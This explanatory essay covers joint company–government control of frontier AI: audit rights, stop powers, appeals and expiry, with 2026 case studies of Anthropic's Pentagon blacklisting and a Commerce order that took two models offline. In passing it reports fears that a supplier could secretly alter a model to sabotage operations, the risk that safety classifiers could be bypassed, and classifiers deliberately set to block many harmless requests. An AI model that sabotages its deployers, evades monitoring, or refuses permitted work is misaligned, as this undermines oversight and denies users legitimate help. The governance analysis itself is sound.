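# Joint Corporate and State Governance of AI: Audit Rights, Stop Powers, Appeal and Expiry Under Stress

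## What hybrid governance is and how its reliability can be tested

Hybrid governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the joint control of AI systems by the companies that build them and the governments that buy, test, restrict or partly direct them. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop largely with private money. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about these models, including how quickly to build them and when to release them. Governments have gained a say in those decisions through purchase contracts, voluntary testing agreements, executive orders and statutes.

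A hybrid arrangement is an ongoing relationship in which a company and a state each hold part of the power over an AI system, by contract, voluntary agreement, order or law. People in such arrangements will make mistakes. A company may release a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, or an agency may block a harmless model on bad evidence. Mistakes are harder to correct under stress, meaning when a party that could correct them would lose money, time, security or standing by doing so. Proposals for making correction reliable under stress repeatedly include four devices: audit rights, stop powers, appeal and expiry. Whether an arrangement needs them is an empirical question, and answering it requires care about what would count as evidence.

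### Between regulation and ownership

Under plain regulation, the state writes general rules and punishes breaches, and the company makes every decision about its own product within those rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches how such rules might develop for frontier AI. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, report on their security, and later open their data centres to auditors. The last step would be a release gate, where a regulator decides from test results whether a model may be released. Notification is ordinary regulation, but the release gate is already hybrid because the company and the regulator must both agree before a particular model reaches the public.

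Ordinary purchasing involves even less sharing. A ministry that buys word-processing software has no say in how the seller develops it, and if it dislikes the terms it can buy something else. An AI contract becomes hybrid when the two sides bargain over how the model may be used and neither can easily walk away, as happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Nationalisation, at the other end, removes the company as a separate party. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into US government agencies that produce AI as a public good.

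In 2024, a group of AI governance researchers used the term "soft nationalization" for government control that stops short of a full takeover. They thought a Manhattan Project-style takeover unlikely because the industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Instead, they expected the US government to add policy measures one after another as its security worries grew. These measures included monitoring, resident government liaisons, licences for training runs, limits on customers and seats on company boards. One critic replied that the legal and economic obstacles to a full takeover would matter little if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence. The researchers answered that even a worried government might gain little from owning the companies, since it could control them without ownership.

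The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization is under way in the United States and that the contest is now over authority. The article describes three stages. Governments first seek visibility through reporting and model evaluations. They then move to conditional permission, such as gated releases and approved lists of users. The third stage is operational integration, with classified development and priority access to hardware. Voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, belongs to the visibility stage.

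The meaning of "soft nationalization" has since shifted. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, applies "soft" to government equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and opposes these along with outright ownership. "Soft nationalization" also implies that state control will keep growing, whereas "hybrid arrangement" describes only who holds what at a given moment.

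An executive order of June 2026 is an example of hybrid governance. According to The Cairo Review, it lets developers volunteer for a 30-day pathway that gives the federal government access to a model before release.

- **The model** stays with the company, which trains it, runs it and can change it.
- **The money** is mostly private. Investors and customers pay for the model and the company bears the cost of any delay, though the government is also a customer whose orders the company may want.
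- **The secrets** lie on both sides. The company knows how it built the model, while the government's benchmarks are classified.
- **The legal force** belongs to the state, but mostly outside the pathway. The order creates no licence that officials could refuse, so an official who wanted to block a release would have to reach for some other power, such as export controls.

The company and the government each lack some of the information they need to judge the other. The company may not learn why officials worry about its model, and officials depend on the company for much of what they know about the model.

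### Two kinds of error and four conditions

A missed stop is a failure to halt something that should be halted, and a false stop halts something that should go ahead. The distinction comes from statistics, where the two mistakes are called type I and type II errors. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) brought both into a theory of organisational reliability and applied it to NASA, which can launch a shuttle it should have held or ground one that was fit to fly.

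Reviewers can fail to stop a dangerous model or wrongly stop a safe one, and guarding against one error tends to increase the other. Suppose that three reviewers judge every new model independently, and each catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. If any single reviewer can stop a release, fewer than 1% of dangerous models get through, but about 14% of safe ones are held up. If all three must agree to stop a release, almost no safe models are held up, but 49% of dangerous ones get through. The same trade-off applies to how much evidence a stop requires. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, concede that a low threshold for stopping disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger pass.

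An audit right is an outsider's enforceable right to see the evidence needed to judge the operating organisation's conduct. It guards against missed stops by exposing dangers that might otherwise go unseen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep, secure access to non-public information, which can include model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Current practice falls well short of that. Outside assessors who have such access usually get it through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the assessment's timing and scope and the publication of its results.

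Even broad audit rights have technical limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Auditors may also lack independence. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this case to warn against supervisors in name only.

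The word "enforceable" matters in the definition. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of public-sector AI rules, found that an agency can have a duty that no one has a right to invoke. The agency can then meet every internal requirement while the person affected never learns that AI played a part. The study describes a range from internal duties, through rights that a public official enforces, to rights that a person can take to court. Colorado's AI law falls in the middle because it gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce these rights. An assessment of any audit right or appeal therefore has to establish who can invoke it.

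A stop power is the authority to halt training, release or use, including through a stop-work clause in a contract. It also guards against missed stops, once somebody knows of the danger. Who holds the power must be clear in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that effective incident response depends on defined authority to take disruptive actions, such as pausing a model's further training or disabling an affected application. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". That seems right for machinery as well as for people, since an official with a valid power to switch off a model may find that nobody has worked out which customers' systems would fail with it.

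An appeal is a review of a decision by someone who did not make it and can reverse it. Appeals are mainly useful against false stops, and their value depends on speed, because a company that wins after a year has still been stopped for that year. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published record of every override. They also want the supervisor's decisions *not* to act recorded and reviewed. This would allow review of missed stops, which most appeals don't cover because only the party that was stopped can bring them.

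Expiry is a date on which a power or agreement ends unless someone deliberately renews, or reauthorises, it. It guards against powers continuing after the reason for them has gone. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which proposes ways of balancing power among states, companies, people and AI systems, recommends periodically reauthorising AI systems' authority to make decisions and compares this with emergency state powers that lapse unless renewed. Unlike the other conditions, expiry can also end a useful safeguard, either through inattention or because a party that dislikes it only has to wait.

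### Secrecy and disputes

These conditions most often fail in two places, and in both of them the right still exists on paper.

Classified review is the examination of secret evidence or secret standards by people with security clearance. It is meant to allow audit and appeal where publication would do harm. The US Supreme Court's decision in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) illustrates the difficulty. In January 1991 the Navy cancelled a $4.8 billion contract for the A-12, a stealth military plane that was almost two years late, and demanded back about $1.35 billion that it had already paid. The contractors went to court and argued in their defence that the government had withheld knowledge about building stealth aircraft that they had needed to do the job.

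The government did provide a limited form of classified review. Ten members of the contractors' legal team received access to secret material on two earlier stealth aircraft, and four of them also saw the most sensitive parts. But witnesses revealed more secrets in testimony in 1993, the Air Force invoked the state-secrets privilege, and the trial court concluded that any ruling on the defence would be a sham because so many facts were hidden. Twenty years after the cancellation, the Supreme Court held unanimously that neither side could obtain relief, so the government could not recover its $1.35 billion and the contractors could not collect the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

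Leaving the parties where they stood was tolerable for an aircraft that would never fly. With an AI model in service, the same approach would leave the model running, or leave it off, for as long as the information remained secret. The Supreme Court observed that contracting parties can plan around a predictable rule, which is a reason to settle the matter before anyone signs.

A conflict procedure is the set of steps agreed in advance for settling a dispute between the parties, including what each must do in the meantime. The interim rule may matter more than the final ruling. Leaving the model running causes a missed stop for the length of the dispute if the company is wrong, and shutting it down causes a false stop for just as long if the agency is wrong. Many AI arrangements have no such procedure. After a mid-2026 dispute over access to an Anthropic model, The Cairo Review found no settled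 mechanism for resolving disagreements among AI companies, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and policymakers.

A stop power written into a contract helps only while both sides stay in the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend contracts as an early step, but admit that they are weakest when they are most needed, because a laboratory that would lose years of work by stopping can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. They conclude that durable oversight will need statute.

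### A chain of four steps

Stress at a single point does so much damage because an organisation corrects a fault only if four steps all succeed: someone detects it, someone reports it to a person with authority, that person decides to act, and the action comes in time. If the steps are independent, the probability of correcting the fault is the product of the four steps' probabilities of success.

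| Situation | Detect | Report | Decide | Act in time | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 66% |
| Stress on the decision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 22% |
| Stress on reporting and decision | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 7% |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI arrangement, but the structure applies to real cases. Four steps that each look dependable together leave a third of faults uncorrected, and to correct nine faults in ten, each step would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. If stress cuts the decision step's chance of success to 0.3, only 30% of faults would be corrected even if the other three steps never failed. Better auditing alone therefore cannot make an arrangement reliable when the person who must decide has strong reasons to wait. The same chain applies to a false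 stop. The company has to learn the grounds for the decision, get an appeal in front of a reviewer, win it, and regain access while it still matters.

The weak assumption is that safeguards fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about backup systems, collects cases in which engineers multiplied failure probabilities and a single cause then produced several failures. In 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because they had all flown into the same cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had considered such a loss practically impossible. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its guidance computer failed and handed over to an identical backup, which had failed in the same way. Institutional safeguards can also fail from a common cause. One large contract can make a company's engineers reluctant to report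 a fault, its executives reluctant to act on it and the government customer reluctant to hear of it.

Shared causes of failure affect chains and backups differently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines backups, where any one layer is enough to prevent disaster. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

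When every step in a chain has to work, a shared cause of failure can raise the chain's overall success rate while making it much less reliable under stress. Suppose a chain has four steps, one case in ten involves stress, and each step succeeds with probability 0.95 in calm cases and 0.45 in stressed ones. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time on average. If the steps failed independently, the chain would succeed 66% of the time. It instead succeeds 74% of the time, because the failures are concentrated in the same few cases, but under stress it succeeds only 4% of the time. An arrangement like this would build up a good record of routine corrections and fail almost every time it was really needed, so its record in calm cases is a poor guide to its reliability under stress.

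Faults can also be corrected through a substitute, which is something outside the arrangement, such as a court, a leak or a rival supplier, that makes up for a missing condition. If the chain has a 22% chance of correcting a fault and an independent substitute has a 30% chance, the two together correct about 45% of faults. This gain again depends on independence, and extra safeguards can also do harm. Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argued that posting more guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several protections; social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others; and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of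 the three. In hybrid governance, shirking could mean that a company's safety staff and a government tester each do less because the other exists.

### What would count against the four conditions

It is easy to confuse the claims that a condition is necessary, sufficient or helpful, but different evidence counts against each. A condition is *necessary* if an arrangement will not reliably correct serious errors under stress without it, and *sufficient* if having it is enough for reliable correction. It is *helpful* if it raises the chance of correction, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Credit Suisse is a counterexample to the claim that stop powers are sufficient. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and had voiced concerns for years, yet never used its strongest powers before the collapse in 2023. The case doesn't show whether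 such powers are necessary. A single case is also weak evidence against the claim that a condition is helpful, because testing that claim requires comparing success rates with and without the condition.

The claim that a condition is necessary is the strongest of these claims, and it needs a test that it could fail. It loses support when people correct serious errors in time, under stress, without the condition or a substitute for it, in cases that nobody chose for their good outcome. Cases of trivial errors or late corrections don't show whether people can correct dangerous errors in time without the condition. Where correction required little sacrifice, good will may have been enough. If a leak exposed the fault, outsiders still needed to see the evidence, and the case shows only that a formal audit right was not the only way for them to get it.

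A numerical example shows why the requirement about choosing cases matters. Suppose that the absence of some condition cuts the decision step's probability of success from 0.9 to 0.3, as in the table. A stressed case without the condition then ends in correction 22% of the time, against 66% if the condition made no difference. A corrected case is therefore three times as probable if the condition makes no difference, and an uncorrected case is about 2.3 times as probable if it does. One success is weak evidence that the condition makes no difference, since even the weakened chain works about once in five attempts. Three successes in three cases chosen without regard to outcome would be much stronger evidence, with a probability of about 1% if the condition matters and 28% if it does not. But if a researcher chose the cases because they ended well, every case would be a success whether or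 not the condition matters, so the count would provide no evidence either way.

The clause about substitutes is open to abuse. Almost any successful correction involves a journalist, a judge or a worried customer in some way, so a defender of the four conditions could always call one of them a substitute. No evidence could then count against the claim, and it would be worth little. Researchers should therefore ask what the supposed substitute did, which missing condition it replaced, and whether the correction would probably have happened without it. They should also define "serious", "timely" and "stressful" before they look at outcomes, so that they can't adjust the definitions to fit the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the same reason for writing down a medical trial's pass mark beforehand.

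An error that nobody detected leaves no case to study, and undetected errors are probably most common where outsiders have no right to look. Whatever definitions are used, the record will therefore tend to make arrangements without audit rights look more reliable than they are.

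## Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, left an unusually full public record because Anthropic sued and the government filed its internal papers in open court. It began as a disagreement over what the military may do with a commercial AI model and became a fight over how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. Both sides were under heavy stress. The department was at war and using Anthropic's model in military operations, while the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. Of audit rights, stop powers, appeal and expiry, only appeal gave Anthropic any real help.

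### From agreement to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

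Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for other customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Lin found that these exclusions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Anthropic had no audit right and could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms. It also had no stop power, because it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

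In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met his concern about surveillance. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every department contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause, which left the negotiators little room to compromise.

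Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

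The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct companies to put government orders first. Nobody has settled how it would apply to an AI model. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, separates two demands the government might make. It might require access to an existing model on its own terms, which resembles the orders it has long placed with manufacturers. It might also demand the removal of refusals that come from the model's training, which would mean making the company train a different model. It is much less clear whether the law can compel a company to create a new product. The government never carried out its threat to use the Act, but the threat later hurt its case in court, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security three days before Hegseth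 called the company a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

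The legal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The ordinary route for a contract dispute

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 normally governs disputes over federal contracts. The contractor first submits a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. For a claim above $100,000, the officer must decide within 60 days or name a date for the decision. A dissatisfied contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Either ruling can be appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.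 Until the dispute is resolved, the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working and follow the officer's decision. This favours the government, which gets its work done during the dispute and pays afterwards if it was wrong.

Anthropic's agreement was of a different type. The company's July 2025 announcement of the award described it as a prototype "other transaction agreement". Congress lets the department use other transactions for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. They are exempt from most procurement rules and generally from the Contract Disputes Act, and the parties write their own disputes clause. Lin's 59-page ruling does not describe such a clause in Anthropic's agreement or suggest that either side invoked one.

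Much of the military's use of Claude also fell outside any direct agreement with Anthropic. The department had used Claude through other contractors' platforms since March 2025, and it was those contractors that had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. A subcontractor generally cannot bring a claim against the government under the Contract Disputes Act, because its contract is with another company.

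Even a well-drafted dispute clause could not have settled the main disagreement, which was about the terms of future work. Dispute procedures are for interpreting what the parties have already agreed, and neither side had a duty to agree to anything new. A clause would have been better suited to a smaller disagreement between the department and Anthropic, about whether the existing policy permitted certain military uses of Claude. A quick, agreed way to answer such questions might have kept that disagreement from being treated, within weeks, as evidence that Anthropic was hostile.

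### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's designation rested on two laws with similar purposes and different wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
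| Less intrusive measures | must not be reasonably available | must not be reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | no advance notice required by the statute | notice and a chance to respond first, except in urgent cases |
| Where to challenge it | ordinary federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |

The 2018 law gives a supplier 60 days from notice to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). The older law has no such provision, so Anthropic went to court in San Francisco to challenge the designation made under that law, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

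Either designation alone was enough to keep Anthropic out of sensitive military systems, so Anthropic had to win in both courts. This gave the government an advantage unrelated to the merits. If Anthropic had a 60% chance of winning each case and the outcomes were independent, its chance of winning both would be 36%.

### Opposite answers in the first month

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252 until the court could decide the case. Kapoor (2026), in *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*, reported her central reason, which was that the government was free to stop buying Claude but appeared to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She delayed the order for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for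 an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation (*Order*, 2026). Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide them. They compared the harm that each side would suffer during the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable losses, because it could not recover the money if it won. But they said that these losses were mainly financial and that the company had not shown that the government had silenced it. They also wrote that suspending the designation would force the military to prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

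Their account of what a stay would do is open to question. Without the designation, the department could still have ended its purchases through normal procurement, as Lin's injunction expressly allowed. Excluding Anthropic as a subcontractor would have been harder, because the department has less direct control over which models its other suppliers build into their products. Together, the two orders let Anthropic keep its contracts with other agencies but prevented it from entering new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

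### Control of a wartime supplier

The government argued that a supplier of wartime technology must not be able to decide what the military may do during an operation. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either exclusion. If so, his alarm is understandable, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a vendor's approval. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

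A second concern was that Anthropic might add new limits later. At the argument on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Katsas pressed Anthropic on the same point, saying that the department would need a new model within months, so it hardly mattered whether the current one was safe from interference. This argument is serious because a military that builds its systems around one company's model depends on that company's future decisions, which a test of today's model can't reveal.

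The department also said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Its lawyer Eric Hamilton told Lin in March that the company might go beyond raising concerns and secretly alter its software so that it failed to work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that supports the administration's position, defended the department without relying on the risk of sabotage. It accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

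### Retaliation and less intrusive options

Anthropic answered that a buyer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. The company had offered to help with the transition, and both statutes require officials to consider less intrusive measures first. Swingle replied that the department had needed to act quickly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, although removing it abruptly might also have endangered operations.

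The technical evidence favoured Anthropic on the most dramatic charge. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that the company would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the charge and discussed only the risk in future updates. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test every new model, and that the department decides when to install it.

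Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors cannot yet rule out significant deception by an AI company, so the department's tests might well miss a hidden behaviour. But the same is true of every company's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic in particular, and the evidence for it was largely the company's own statements.

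Anthropic's retaliation claim drew on the government's words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic took an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also kept seeking the company's help. In April, Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with the White House, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. Seeking that help is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company would poison its software, though an agency might reasonably want a distrusted supplier's best model for defensive work.

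### The judgments of August and September

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave her final ruling on 27 August, in Anthropic's favour on nearly every claim. She held that the government had punished protected speech and would not have acted as it did over the contract terms alone. She also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company that the department had labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had held that, unless the government shows particular urgency, it must give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a reply before it applies such a label.

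She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, because the law was aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. Officials had also broken procedural rules. Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks. Even so, he had judged whether Anthropic was dangerous while his own negotiation with the company was failing, and an independent assessor might have caught his mistake about remote access.

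Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin's ruling also left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under section 4713 (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also held that "manipulate" and "deny" in the statute do not require a bad motive. Under this reading, a company's conduct can make it a supply chain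 risk even if it has good intentions and acts openly.

Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes this warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

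Some of the conflict between the two courts comes from the statutes. "An adversary" is a narrower category than "any person", and "manipulate" is easier to stretch to cover an open contractual limit than "subvert" is. The courts were also reviewing measures of different scope. Lin was reviewing a ban across the whole government and a boycott by private companies, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is closer to a buyer's ordinary freedom to choose. But the judges also disagreed about what had happened, which the different wording of the statutes cannot explain. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted over a contract term and not over Anthropic's views, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

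Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

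If the September ruling stands, any company that writes a use limit into a defence contract, and can enforce it, will give the department a possible legal ground for excluding it. Companies will be able to keep such limits only if they can afford to lose their military business.

### OpenAI's replacement agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It later published extracts and an explanation, but not the whole contract. The extracts allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They restrict autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, and limit surveillance to what existing law allows. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

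Anthropic's exclusions applied even to lawful uses, so the company could object without accusing the department of breaking the law. Under OpenAI's terms, most objections depend on what the law or department policy requires, and the department's lawyers will usually be the first to interpret that. OpenAI maintained that the contract tied the department to the laws and policies in force at signing. That would protect OpenAI against later changes in policy, but not against a permissive reading of the original policies.

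OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to check what the department does. It said that it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve security-cleared staff. If this works as described, it gives the company some visibility on classified networks, where Anthropic had none. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the business. The published terms don't show whether he was right. Cleared staff who see a suspicious use may be unable to describe it to anyone outside, and the extracts give no independent body the right to inspect how the models are used.

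OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. This is a weak stop power because the company would first have to satisfy itself from classified evidence that a breach had occurred, then give up the revenue and face a department that had excluded the last supplier to refuse its terms. The government risks less by leaving, since it can usually end a contract for its own convenience and has other possible suppliers.

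### The speed and limits of the appeals

Anthropic's appeal to the courts worked fastest against the broadest measures. Lin halted the government-wide ban and the boycott 17 days after the company sued, and the government complied for the five months before her final ruling. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the boycott. The lawsuit also partly made up for the lack of an audit right by forcing the department to produce the memo behind the designation. The claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude in the middle of an operation collapsed soon after the company had a chance to answer it.

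Anthropic's appeals against its exclusion from military work had achieved nothing by November. The department offered to reconsider its decision but did not answer until June, and the exclusion stayed in place. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days from petition to judgment, even on an accelerated schedule. In March the department had given its staff until 1 September, or 180 days, to remove Anthropic's products. If it had kept to that timetable, a victory on 25 September would have come too late to keep Claude in those systems. AI models go out of date within months, so a delay that long may harm a supplier as much as losing the case.

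A court could lift the designation, but it could not make lost customers come back or make the government pay for lost sales. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about their association with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had noted some gains for Anthropic, including a jump in its app's popularity. But the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, more than ten times the maximum value of the agreement signed in July 2025.

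Whether the exclusion was a false stop depends on which court was right, so the case is not yet a clear success or failure for appeal. The litigation also left the original disagreement unresolved, because the judges reviewed how the government had treated a supplier and did not have to decide whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to run lethal weapons without a human. Anthropic's refusal was a check on that use, but it depended on the department keeping its word. If the department now gets the same capability from a company that accepts all lawful uses, the department itself will largely decide whether it is safe.

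## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department used a different power against the company. On 12 June 2026, within hours of receiving a letter from Commerce, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. Most users did not regain access until July. The letter had no end date and offered no appeal. The government has never published the evidence behind it, so outsiders still disagree about whether officials contained a danger or shut down a safe product.

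### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, for cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block what look like requests for help with an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

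The government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved the release. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had released the model despite knowing that someone might bypass the safeguards.

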